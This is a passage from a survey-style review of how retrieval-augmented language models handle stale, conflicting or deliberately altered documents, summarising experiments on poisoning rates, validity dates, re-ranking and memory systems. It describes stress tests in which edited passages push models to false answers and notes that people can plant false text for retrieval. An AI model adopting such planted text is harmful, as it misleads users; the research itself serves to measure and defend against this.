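They collected 317 such reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. The documents are about a line long and give a year and a recommendation, so they contain fewer clues to their age than a real web page does.

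Their first measure is the poisoning rate P, the share of previously right answers that one stale document overturns:

P = (1/|E|) × Σ [answer to question i with the stale document ≠ current answer]

E is the set of questions the model answers correctly with no document, |E| is the number of such questions, and the sum runs over E. The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so an unclear answer counts as overturned. Questions the model gets wrong without a document are excluded, to separate the harm done by retrieval from gaps in the model's own knowledge.

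The prompt made a large difference. The table gives the poisoning rate on medical questions, in percent. The instruction was to use the document and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation".

| Prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Document with its year, no instruction | 37 | 30 |
| Document labelled "most current", no instruction | 61 | 34 |
| Document with its year, instruction to follow it | 75 | 66 |
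| Document labelled "most current", instruction to follow it | 76 | 66 |

Adding the instruction to a plainly dated document overturned 19 more answers in each model and restored none. Even the neutral prompt overturned about a third of the right answers. Outside medicine, Llama 8B lost only 15 to 17 percent, but Qwen 7B still lost 29 to 44 percent.

Larger models were not consistently safer. Across four open models and four fields, Llama 70B had both the highest rate under the instruction, 91 percent in medicine, and the lowest, 17 percent in software. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, answered 92 to 100 percent of questions correctly without documents, depending on the field. When given one stale document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

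The paper does not state which prompt GPT-5.5 received, but its description of the standard test suggests it was the one that tells the model to follow the document. If so, the 74 lost answers show how far the model obeyed that instruction over its own knowledge. They do not show how often it would make this mistake if given an outdated page without the instruction.

Telling models to distrust documents could also make them reject accurate corrections. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current medical document under the same instruction, the models corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had got wrong on their own, and changed none of their right answers to wrong ones. Models need such corrections most for recent changes. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question about long-settled medical reversals but only 87 percent of those about recent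 ones, while Qwen 7B fell from 97 to 61 percent. In these cases, whether a model should let a document override its parametric knowledge depends on whether the document still applies.

### Publication dates and validity boundaries

The poisoning test compares documents that give different advice, so it cannot isolate the effect of time. For a cleaner test, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying, a point called the validity boundary. Each model was given the same old document twice and had to choose between the old answer and the new one. Only the date of the question changed, with one date before the boundary and the other after it.

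The second measure, G, is the share of old answers while the document was valid minus the share after its replacement:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

A model that always switches at the boundary scores 1, and one that ignores the date of the question scores 0. One version of the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question. The other two added a sentence or a small table showing when the recommendation stopped applying.

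| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only dates, Qwen 72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 reversals and Llama 70B on 7. Given a stated boundary, Qwen switched on all 50 with either the sentence or the table, while Llama switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

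The models' poor scores when given only publication dates are partly understandable. Plenty of medical advice from 2015 still holds, and a publication date does not show whether advice has been withdrawn. To reject the old advice, the model would have to know from training that it had been reversed. If the text states how long it is valid, the model only has to compare two dates. The ferry company would help a large model far more by printing "valid until 30 September" on the timetable than by printing the publication date.

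Ahmed and colleagues then studied how the two large models use this information internally. For every token in a prompt, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers called the token's internal state. The researchers ran two prompts that differed only in the date of the question. The document was still valid on the first date but had expired by the second. They copied the internal state at the date from the first run into the second, let the second run continue, and measured the gap between the two answers in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

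The swap moved the gap towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen 72B and 7.82 in Llama 70B. Swapping in the opposite direction moved the gap back towards the new answer. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the gap by at most 0.04 logits.

These totals almost exactly match the effect of changing the date in the prompt itself, as expected, because the swap took place at the first layer, where the state holds little beyond the date. In Llama, 75 percent of the effect had reached the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer, by layer 39. In Qwen, 80 percent had reached it by layer 63. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, made the main early contribution.

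The same attention components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and check a number against a threshold, so the models seem to handle expiry dates with general comparison machinery they already have. The test covered 20 questions per model, all of which the model already preferred to answer correctly at both dates. It therefore explains how the models switch answers when they succeed, but doesn't estimate how often they succeed.

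A model may recognise that a document is old and still rely on it. When asked to judge medical documents, Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate test, where it was told to follow the document, it answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly. It had answered those 35 correctly without a document.

### Ranking newer pages higher

If models handle old pages badly, a developer can try to keep those pages out of the context. One common method adds a bonus for recency to the similarity score. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this formula with its default settings:

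score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

The recency bonus halves every 14 days. If the current ferry timetable is 150 days old and has a similarity of 0.9 to the question, it scores 0.63, with almost nothing from the bonus. A notice about the ferry café, posted today with a similarity of 0.6, scores 0.72 and ranks above it. A half-life of two weeks may suit news, but it ranks a timetable that is valid all summer too low. Re-ranking also cannot recover a page that the first search missed, and according to the paper, the newest relevant item is often absent from the closest matches.

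Facts can go out of date at different rates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) works through a patient's record in which every fact has a shelf life of 90 days. A genetic test result that is 160 days old but permanently true scores 0.084, below useless blood-pressure readings that are 100 days old and score 0.218. When the genetic result has a shelf life of more than ten years, it moves up to second place and the old readings drop to zero. *Chronofy* (2026) also uses separate rates, and caps the confidence of an answer at the validity of the stalest evidence behind it. But a steady rate of decay can't capture sudden changes, such as a court overturning a precedent that has stood for forty years.

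Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that weighted similarity and recency equally and added a small bonus for explicit mentions of replacing earlier guidance. Every question had one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two fields, but it remained above 50 percent in all four comparisons. Without dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1.0 to 4.0 points, none of them significantly, and the fourth got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

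Dates on the web are often misleading, because fixing a typo can reset a page's "last updated" line. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how dates affect language models used as re-rankers. They asked seven models to rank passages by relevance, then added invented publication dates and asked again. One passage moved 95 places out of 100. In pairs that human judges had rated equally relevant, the dates reversed up to 25 percent of a model's choices on average. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The larger ones were less affected, and passages in GPT-4o's rankings moved about two places on average. A developer who adds a recency bonus to such a re-ranker may be counting recency twice.

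### Storing how long each fact holds

A document's date may not match the period when its facts are true. An article from 2023 may describe events of 2020, and one from 2018 may state something that stayed true until 2022. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) therefore splits documents into single facts and stores each with a start and an end date. The system takes these dates from the text where it can. Otherwise, it uses the document's date as the start and leaves the end date open until at least two sources give a newer, conflicting value.

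They compared this with filtering whole documents by date, using questions about facts that changed over time. They measured temporal correctness as the share of facts in the answers that were valid at the time of the question.

| Method | Temporal correctness | Share of needed facts in the top 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passage search | 0.840 | 0.497 |
| Search with a date filter | 0.921 | 0.002 |
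| Facts with start and end dates | 0.931 | 0.343 |

The date filter scores well on correctness because it retrieves almost nothing. Storing intervals is a much better tradeoff, but it still lowers recall. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that it doesn't, yet by their own figures it misses about three in ten of the needed facts that ordinary search would find. When they switched off the validity check, recall rose by 11.8 percentage points. The method also treats changes to a Wikipedia article as changes in the world, so it can record a corrected typo as a new fact.

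### Removing superseded facts

Another approach retires an old fact as soon as a new one arrives. Yadav's system breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "service, port, 8000". When it reads "service, port, 8080", it finds the same subject and relation with a different value, so it can close the old entry without a measure of similarity. The old entry stays in the history but no longer appears in searches for current facts.

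On four small sets of invented software updates, a 7B model forced to answer gave the outdated value in 15 to 40 percent of cases with ordinary retrieval, and in 0 to 3 percent when the old values were removed. The statements followed simple templates, and Yadav expects correctly extracting facts from ordinary prose to be the harder problem.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured what happens when the system misjudges which facts are old. With perfect labels, deleting stale facts raised accuracy by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points in three models, compared with keeping every fact unlabelled. When each label had a 50% chance of being replaced with a wrong one, deletion lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points.

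Deleting current facts by mistake did more harm than keeping stale ones. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, where 20 percent of the relevant labels were wrong, deletion still gained 18.0 points if the errors left stale facts in place, but only 4.7 if they removed current ones. At 40 percent, deletion gained 10.7 points with the first kind of error and lost 3.3 with the second. When a stale fact remains alongside the current one, the model can sometimes still choose correctly, but it cannot choose a fact that the system has deleted.

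Keeping every fact and labelling the old ones avoids that loss, but wrong labels can mislead the model. Labels helped GPT-4o mini when they were right, but lowered its score by 11.8 points at the highest error rate because the model relied on them. Vinayaka recommends deleting facts only after checking on similar data how often the system removes ones it needs, and otherwise keeping everything without labels.

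### When an old value becomes right again

All these methods assume that the newer value is the right one. Suppose the last Sunday boat leaves at 18:40 in winter and 19:15 in summer, and the ferry company reuses last winter's page each November. In December, the newest page is still the summer timetable. Sorting by newest picks the wrong time, and a system that has retired the winter time may no longer offer it.

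If a system restores an old value whenever it reads it again, an old copy of a page can undo a genuine update. Yadav (2026) proves in *When Old Facts Return* that no fixed rule can always distinguish a real return to an old value from an old copy using only the values and their order. Suppose a system reads 18:40, then 19:15, then 18:40 again. The right answer is 18:40 if the company has returned to its winter timetable, but 19:15 if the system has reopened an old page. The input is the same in both cases, so a fixed rule gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

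Yadav tested what happens when a memory system rereads old pages, using 130 changes taken from software fixes. The system answered 98.5 percent of questions correctly after the updates, but only 10.8 percent after it reread the old statements. A rule against restoring retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7 percent, but by design it would also reject every genuine return to an old value unless the system had other evidence of the change. Sorting by newest did badly even before the old statements were reread. The model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions, probably because the newest statements were often about something else.

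Systems also make errors in practice when a value really does change back to an earlier one. Vinayaka tested Mem0, an open-source memory system, on 102 questions, 17 of which involved such a change. Mem0 answered 4 of those 17 correctly, compared with 49 of the full 102.

To tell the cases apart, a system needs evidence of the change, such as a notice from the ferry company that the winter timetable applies from 1 November. The evidence has to come from a source with authority over the fact, because otherwise the system could treat any old page as a correction. Without such evidence, according to Yadav's proof, the system must either adopt a rule that will sometimes be wrong or abstain.

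## When a document contradicts what the model learned

A document can contradict a model's training because the page is stale or because the training is out of date. In the ferry example, the only page found gives 18:40, but the model learned 19:15. The correct time is 18:40 if the company has changed its timetable since the model was trained, or 19:15 if the page has a misprint. The page could read the same in both cases, so the model can't tell from the page which time to trust.

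### How often they disagree, and which is right

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,000 questions, each paired with ten passages from Google Search. The model's own knowledge conflicted with the passages on 19.2 percent of the questions. In those cases, the model was right 47.4 percent of the time and the passages 52.6 percent. Always following the passages would therefore have been right only slightly more often than always ignoring them, and with fewer than 200 conflicts, the difference could be chance.

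On other questions, the model can be right much more often than the retrieved page. Suppose a model disagrees with the page on 100 questions and is right on 85 of them. The page can be right on at most the other 15, since both may be wrong on some. Always following the page would then give at most 15 percent accuracy on these questions, while always ignoring it would give 85 percent.

Now suppose the questions concern recent events, and the model is right on only 30 of the 100. Ignoring the page gives 30 percent accuracy. Following it gives 70 percent if the page is right on every question the model gets wrong, or 60 percent if neither source is right on 10 of them. The better fixed policy is to follow whichever source is right more often when the two disagree.

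A model's accuracy when it disagrees with a page can be far from its overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 85 percent of 2,000 questions correctly, the retrieved pages are right on 95 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Only the model is right on 85 questions, only the page is right on 285, and both are wrong on 15. If the two always give different answers when both are wrong, they disagree on 385 questions, and the model is right on 22 percent of those. A developer who saw only the 85 percent figure might instruct the model to keep its own answer, which would be the wrong policy here.

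### Swapped names and written passages

Researchers usually study these conflicts by creating them. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked the model whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany.

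They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of responses that give the original answer, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes other responses, although they were common.

The models belonged to the T5 family, which is small and old by current standards. For the main model, the ratio was 27.1 percent on test questions whose answers also appeared in its training questions, but only 1.5 percent on those with new answers. On questions with answers seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15 percent in the smallest model to at least 50 percent in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. Training with less relevant passages also raised the ratio, presumably because the model learned that passages often do not help.

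Longpre and colleagues treated these repeated answers as hallucinations because the given passage did not support them. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data lowered the ratio on familiar questions from 27.1 to 1.9 percent. It also raised accuracy on unedited questions with new answers from 32.9 to 40.0 percent.

Swapping a name in a passage can leave the rest of it pointing to the old answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington. To test whether the clumsy editing was the cause, the researchers had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a different answer.

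The researchers first asked each of eight models for its answer to each question and some background, without giving it any documents. ChatGPT then wrote a passage for a competing answer, and a separate model checked that the passage supported that answer. The researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since it had no firm answer to contradict. Finally, each model chose between its own answer, the competing one and "uncertain".

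The models often kept their own answers when the documents were altered by swapping names, but rarely did when given two passages written to contradict them. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the memorization ratio (the share of answers that followed the model's memory rather than the passages) was 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and between 1.7 and 15.8 percent across all eight models. Both methods were tested on the same models, so the difference must come from the text. Earlier findings that models ignore their documents were therefore partly due to unconvincing documents.

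Some of the written passages were true, however, because when a model's own answer was wrong, the passage argued for the right one. One model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Another passage falsely gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France. The low ratios include both useful corrections and harmful errors, so they measure how readily models follow a coherent passage but not how often this makes them wrong.

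### How plausible the wrong value is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the two outcomes. They wrote nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing a name like Bob Green with Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

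The table shows the percentage of the time six models responded in each way when exactly one of the two sources was right. The remaining responses matched neither source or, in the last column, kept the model's wrong answer.

| Model | Page wrong: adopted its value | Page wrong: kept own right answer | Page right: adopted its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
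| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

All six models adopted correct values from documents more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o adopted nearly twice as many errors. General ability did not predict well how a model resisted errors, since GPT-4o ranked highest on a popular leaderboard at the time.

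The further a document's value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. For example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. Without a document, it answered 20 mg, but the reference value was 30 mg. It adopted the document's value when that was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. A tenfold error is more dangerous if someone acts on it, but the model was more likely to repeat the smaller error.

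Wu and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in its first answer, using token probabilities from the three models that provided them. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's value, depending on the model and subject. This is sensible up to a point, but a model can be confident in an answer that was right when its training ended but is now outdated.

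They also tried using these probabilities to choose between the answers given with and without the document. Because a document tends to raise the probability of any answer based on it, they ranked answers given with a document separately from those given without one, then compared the ranks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but it also kept its own wrong answer over a correct document about four times as often as before. The documents in this test were wrong in half of the conflicts, so the same rule could lower accuracy when documents are mostly reliable.

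Adding four documents on similar subjects also reduced the influence of both good and bad documents. GPT-4o adopted the wrong value 38.3 percent of the time, down from 58.2 percent. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7 to 23.7 percent, and its rate of accepting right values fell from 90.1 to 77.8 percent.

### Tests from 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked each question first without documents, then with a passage in which they had edited one statement to support a chosen wrong answer. They counted how often the system switched to exactly that answer. Like the poisoning rate for stale documents, this count includes only questions the system first answered correctly.

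Each system answered under two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive one told it to prefer its own knowledge when documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table gives the average percentage of right answers that the edited passage replaced. The trivia questions come from TriviaQA, and the medical ones are 1,000 English questions in the style of the US licensing exam.

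| Systems | Trivia, strict | Trivia, permissive | Medical, strict | Medical, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 commercial-scale models | 21.9 | 9.8 | 24.0 | 11.1 |
| 4 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0 | 24.5 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| 4 search agents | 48.0 | 37.6 | 49.9 | 40.1 |

GPT-5.6 had answered 912 of the medical questions correctly on its own. It then adopted the false answer on 21.4 percent of them under the strict instruction and 9.8 percent under the permissive one. These rates are far below GPT-4o's 60.8 percent in *ClashEval*, but the questions, edits and instructions differ, so progress may explain only part of the gap.

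Developers trained the search agents to use a search engine by rewarding successful answers. These agents adopted the most false answers, even when the instruction let them rely on their own knowledge. That training may make a model more likely to accept what it reads as true. However, the agents also differ from the other systems in size and underlying model, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause.

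Telling a model to trust documents can be expected to make it trust false ones more, but the strict instruction brought little benefit in return. With unedited passages, average accuracy on the trivia questions differed by half a point or less between the two instructions in each group.

A separate test measured corrections directly, using 500 trivia questions and compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Llama replaced 64.5 percent of its right answers with false ones under the strict instruction and 50.5 percent under the permissive one. Qwen replaced 63.8 and 54.2 percent. When the models had answered wrongly on their own, a correct passage fixed about the same share of answers under either instruction. The strict and permissive figures were 70.4 and 72.4 percent for Llama, and 73.0 and 72.9 percent for Qwen.

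This evidence favours the permissive instruction for trivia, where answers seldom change. It is weaker for prices, office-holders or medical guidelines, where a model may treat an outdated fact as well known and so reject a correct page.

The position of the false statement in the passage also mattered. In a check of two models on 300 questions, a false answer near the end of the passage replaced correct answers 10 to 11 percentage points more often than one in the middle when the instruction was strict. With the permissive instruction, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

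#### Clean, false and mixed evidence

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, also measured how assertive the wrong answers were. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages per question, some from Wikipedia and some that Llama had written in an encyclopedic tone to contradict the right answer. The table shows how often, in percent, a model gave a wrong answer with the passages after answering correctly without them.

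| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| Three false | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Most of the loss already occurred with the Wikipedia passages. A search had picked these automatically, and some probably did not contain the answer. The false text can account only for the increase over the top row, which for GPT-4o is 14 of 74 questions. The test is too small to rank the two models.

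Yigit-Sert scored the confidence of each response by hand as 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive. For GPT-4o, wrong answers scored an average of 1.61 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. For Llama, the difference was 1.59 points. Since the scale stops at 2, the average with Wikipedia passages must have been at most about 0.4. Wrong answers must therefore have been mostly hedged with Wikipedia passages (top row) and mostly assertive with false ones (bottom row).

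A single false passage among three raised the average by 1.17 points for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. The shift is large, although the questions differ somewhat between rows and one person judged the tone. In one example, a model correctly gave the number of neurons in the human brain as about 86 billion. After receiving two false passages and one from Wikipedia, it gave 97 billion in an equally plain sentence.

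People can also plant false text for a system to retrieve, and a model that readily adopts plausible claims is vulnerable to this.

### Fidelity to the documents or truth about the world

These experiments use different standards for a good answer, so a model could improve on one test by getting worse on the other. Longpre and colleagues hold that a model that reads "Taiwan" in the passage should answer "Taiwan", which *RAG-Stress* would count as an error.

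Whether a model should follow the document or what it learned depends on the user's purpose. An employee who asks about the company's travel rules needs those rules, and what the model learned about other companies can only make the answer worse. The same applies to questions about a contract or a patient's file. But someone who asks a search product for a drug's maximum dose needs the true dose, even if the retrieved page has a misprint.

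*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), which aims to keep answers faithful to the document, first tests what happens when a system simply pushes the model towards the document. On two question sets with altered facts, an ordinary RAG system kept to its trained answer on 13.6 and 16.4 percent of questions. A method that changes how the model picks its words, to favour the document, cut this to 7.3 and 9 percent. But the model then took the wrong detail from the document more often. These errors rose from 5.2 and 7.1 percent to 14.3 and 16.4 percent, so the two kinds of error together became slightly more common.

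*FaithfulRAG* instead has the model list separate factual claims about the question from its training. The system then finds the parts of the document closest to those claims, where any conflict is likely to be. The model drafts an answer from these parts, checks whether they are enough, adds more of the document if they are not, and then reasons to a final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 67.8 to 79.9 percent on one of the two sets and from 69.5 to 86.3 percent on the other. On unaltered versions of both sets, it rose by a little over one point.

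Zhang and colleagues call this score accuracy, but on the altered sets it appears to measure how often the model gives the answer in the altered document. The same model scored only 11.2 percent on each set without a document, as one would expect if the answer key contained false facts. The 86.3 percent is therefore probably a rate of false answers.

*Astute RAG* aims for the correct answer by having the model compare its own knowledge with the retrieved passages. The model first writes a short passage from what it knows, or none if it has no reliable knowledge. The system adds this to the retrieved passages and labels each with its source. The model then groups the passages that agree, discards irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and chooses the one it judges most reliable. Wang and colleagues report that when every retrieved passage was unhelpful, this was the only one of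 the methods they compared that did at least as well as the model without retrieval.

*FaithfulRAG* and *Astute RAG* both begin by having the model write out what it learned in training. *FaithfulRAG* uses the result to find what to read closely, while *Astute RAG* weighs it against the documents. A system built for fidelity will repeat a misprint on the ferry page, while one built for truth may give the old time from the model's training after the timetable has changed.

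That second risk is considerable, because models favour text that agrees with their training. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 one background passage it had written itself and one that contradicted it, its memorization ratio was 65.4 percent, compared with 8.9 percent when both passages contradicted what it had learned. A passage written by the model adds no new evidence, yet it can act as a second source. Wang and colleagues recognise that adding such passages may not help on its own, so their method has the model compare the groups explicitly.

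An answer could serve both aims by giving the time on the page and mentioning that it differs from an earlier one. The main tests give models little opportunity to answer this way. *RAG-Stress* asked for a short phrase with no explanation. The multiple-choice format used by Xie, Zhang and colleagues included "uncertain", but when two passages contradicted a model's own answer, none of the eight models chose it on more than 1.8 percent of the PopQA questions.

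## When the sources contradict one another

Retrieved pages can also disagree, and the right answer depends on why. Suppose the ferry company's page gives 18:40 for the last Sunday boat and the tourist office's page gives 19:15. If boats leave from two harbours, both times may be right. Otherwise, the tourist office may have left an old timetable online, or one of the pages may have a misprint.

### Four kinds of disagreement

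Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a study from Google, sorted disagreements by how a person would typically answer.

| Disagreement | Example from the study | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The biggest airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, but Atlanta by passengers. | Give the answer for each reading. |
| Change over time | Pages give 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage. | Give the current number. |
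| Factual error | One page gives the release date of a television season as 30 May 2017, when its last episode aired. The season began on 4 April. | Give the right date and leave out the wrong one. |
| Real dispute | Some pages recommend fasting for people with diabetes and others advise against it. | Report both sides neutrally. |

When the sources agree, the model should answer directly, without hedging. To tell an ambiguous question from a real dispute, the annotators considered whether one person could accept everything the sources stated. The search snippets are often not enough to judge this. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates belong to different events in the company's history.

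### How often models give the right kind of answer

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators labelled the type of disagreement among the results, and a third reviewed the label. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the share of each type in the dataset does not show how common it is in ordinary searches.

With a standard prompt, the models gave the right kind of answer 59.4 to 68.3 percent of the time. Adding the true type of disagreement to the prompt raised this to between 87.6 and 90.6 percent, an average gain of 24 points. A working system has to predict the type, and the best model did so correctly on only 65.3 percent of questions. Having a model predict the type before answering still produced an average gain of 9 points. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched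 on, in percent.

| Type | Standard prompt | Model guesses the type first | Prompt gives the true type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreement | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Ambiguous question | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false source | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Real dispute | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Cattan and colleagues read 40 of this model's failures. On disputed questions, it sounded too sure, giving only one view or strongly favouring one. When the sources agreed or only some were outdated, it often sounded too unsure, hedging or listing several possible answers even though the matter was settled. Checking citations would not reveal this, because the sources supported 96.2 percent of the model's factual sentences under the standard prompt, and an answer can be one-sided even if every sentence has a sound citation.

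An AI judge decided which answers were of the right kind, and it matched human labels on 89 of 100 examples. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) repeated this check for its own judge, which matched human labels on 92 percent of answers. But about 90 percent of the answers in that sample were of the right kind, so a judge that passed every answer would have done nearly as well. The large gain on disputes is probably real, but differences of a few points between prompts may not be.

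In medicine, naming the type of conflict has helped much less. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with abstracts of published studies. On substantive conflicts, all eight matched the right entities and outcomes more than 95 percent of the time, so they evidently interpreted the individual studies correctly. Yet only 6.3 percent of answers took the required action. Giving the models the category of conflict raised this to 17.1 percent, but made the answers less consistent and less well supported.

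A model can report a dispute only if the search returns both sides. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) put real patients' questions about organ transplants to a system that searched several institutions' handbooks. The handbooks gave conflicting advice, so the answer could depend on which one the system retrieved. Better retrieval revealed far more disagreement than previously estimated. A patient given an answer from a single handbook would have no sign that another hospital advises something else.

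### Ambiguity, false text and noise together

A single search can return documents that disagree in several ways at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test of 500 questions designed around this problem. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. The researchers added up to two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. Each question has 5.5 documents on average.

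One question is about Michael Jordan's year of birth. The basketball player was born in 1963, a professor of the same name was born in 1956, and an altered document gives the year as 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false ones.

The researchers also proposed MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent. Each agent answers from its own document alone, so a single page about the professor cannot be overlooked among several about the player. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. Each agent reads this and keeps or revises its own answer. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. In the example, the agents with 1963 and 1956 keep their answers because these belong to different people, while the agent with 1998 cannot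 justify its answer.

The table shows the percentage of RAMDocs questions answered correctly. *Astute RAG*, described above, compares the documents with what the model learned in training.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | *Astute RAG* | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

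The debate raised Llama's score by only 1.8 points over a single prompt, or nine more correct answers out of 500. With an average of 5.5 documents and three rounds, the debate can take about 20 calls to the model instead of one. The gains were larger on tests with one kind of conflict. On questions with one right answer and subtly altered documents, Llama's score rose from 27.3 to 43.1 percent.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may score higher. The scoring is also strict, since a response that gives two of three valid answers counts as wrong. But the low scores show that it is hard to keep several valid answers while rejecting a false one, because a method designed to find a single true answer tends to drop valid answers as well. That may explain why *Astute RAG* did so badly with GPT-4o-mini.

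### Which source a model follows

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what makes a model adopt one web page's answer over another's. They used contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing each side. They gave the model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and it had to choose one answer. They tested each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model chose the answer that paragraph supported.

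They then edited the paragraphs supporting "yes" and measured the change in win rate. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. Making the text more obviously relevant to the question raised it substantially, even when the only change was an opening line saying that the text was about that question. The models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with how often they followed it.

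The five models date from 2023, and the paragraphs came without web addresses or publication dates. The models in the study ignored signs of quality in the writing, but the study doesn't show whether they would also ignore the name of a trusted publisher.

Two studies suggest that a source's apparent credibility affects which claims a model accepts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people and places, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models favored tables attributed to government agencies, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise found that a false claim swayed models more when it came from an apparently credible source.

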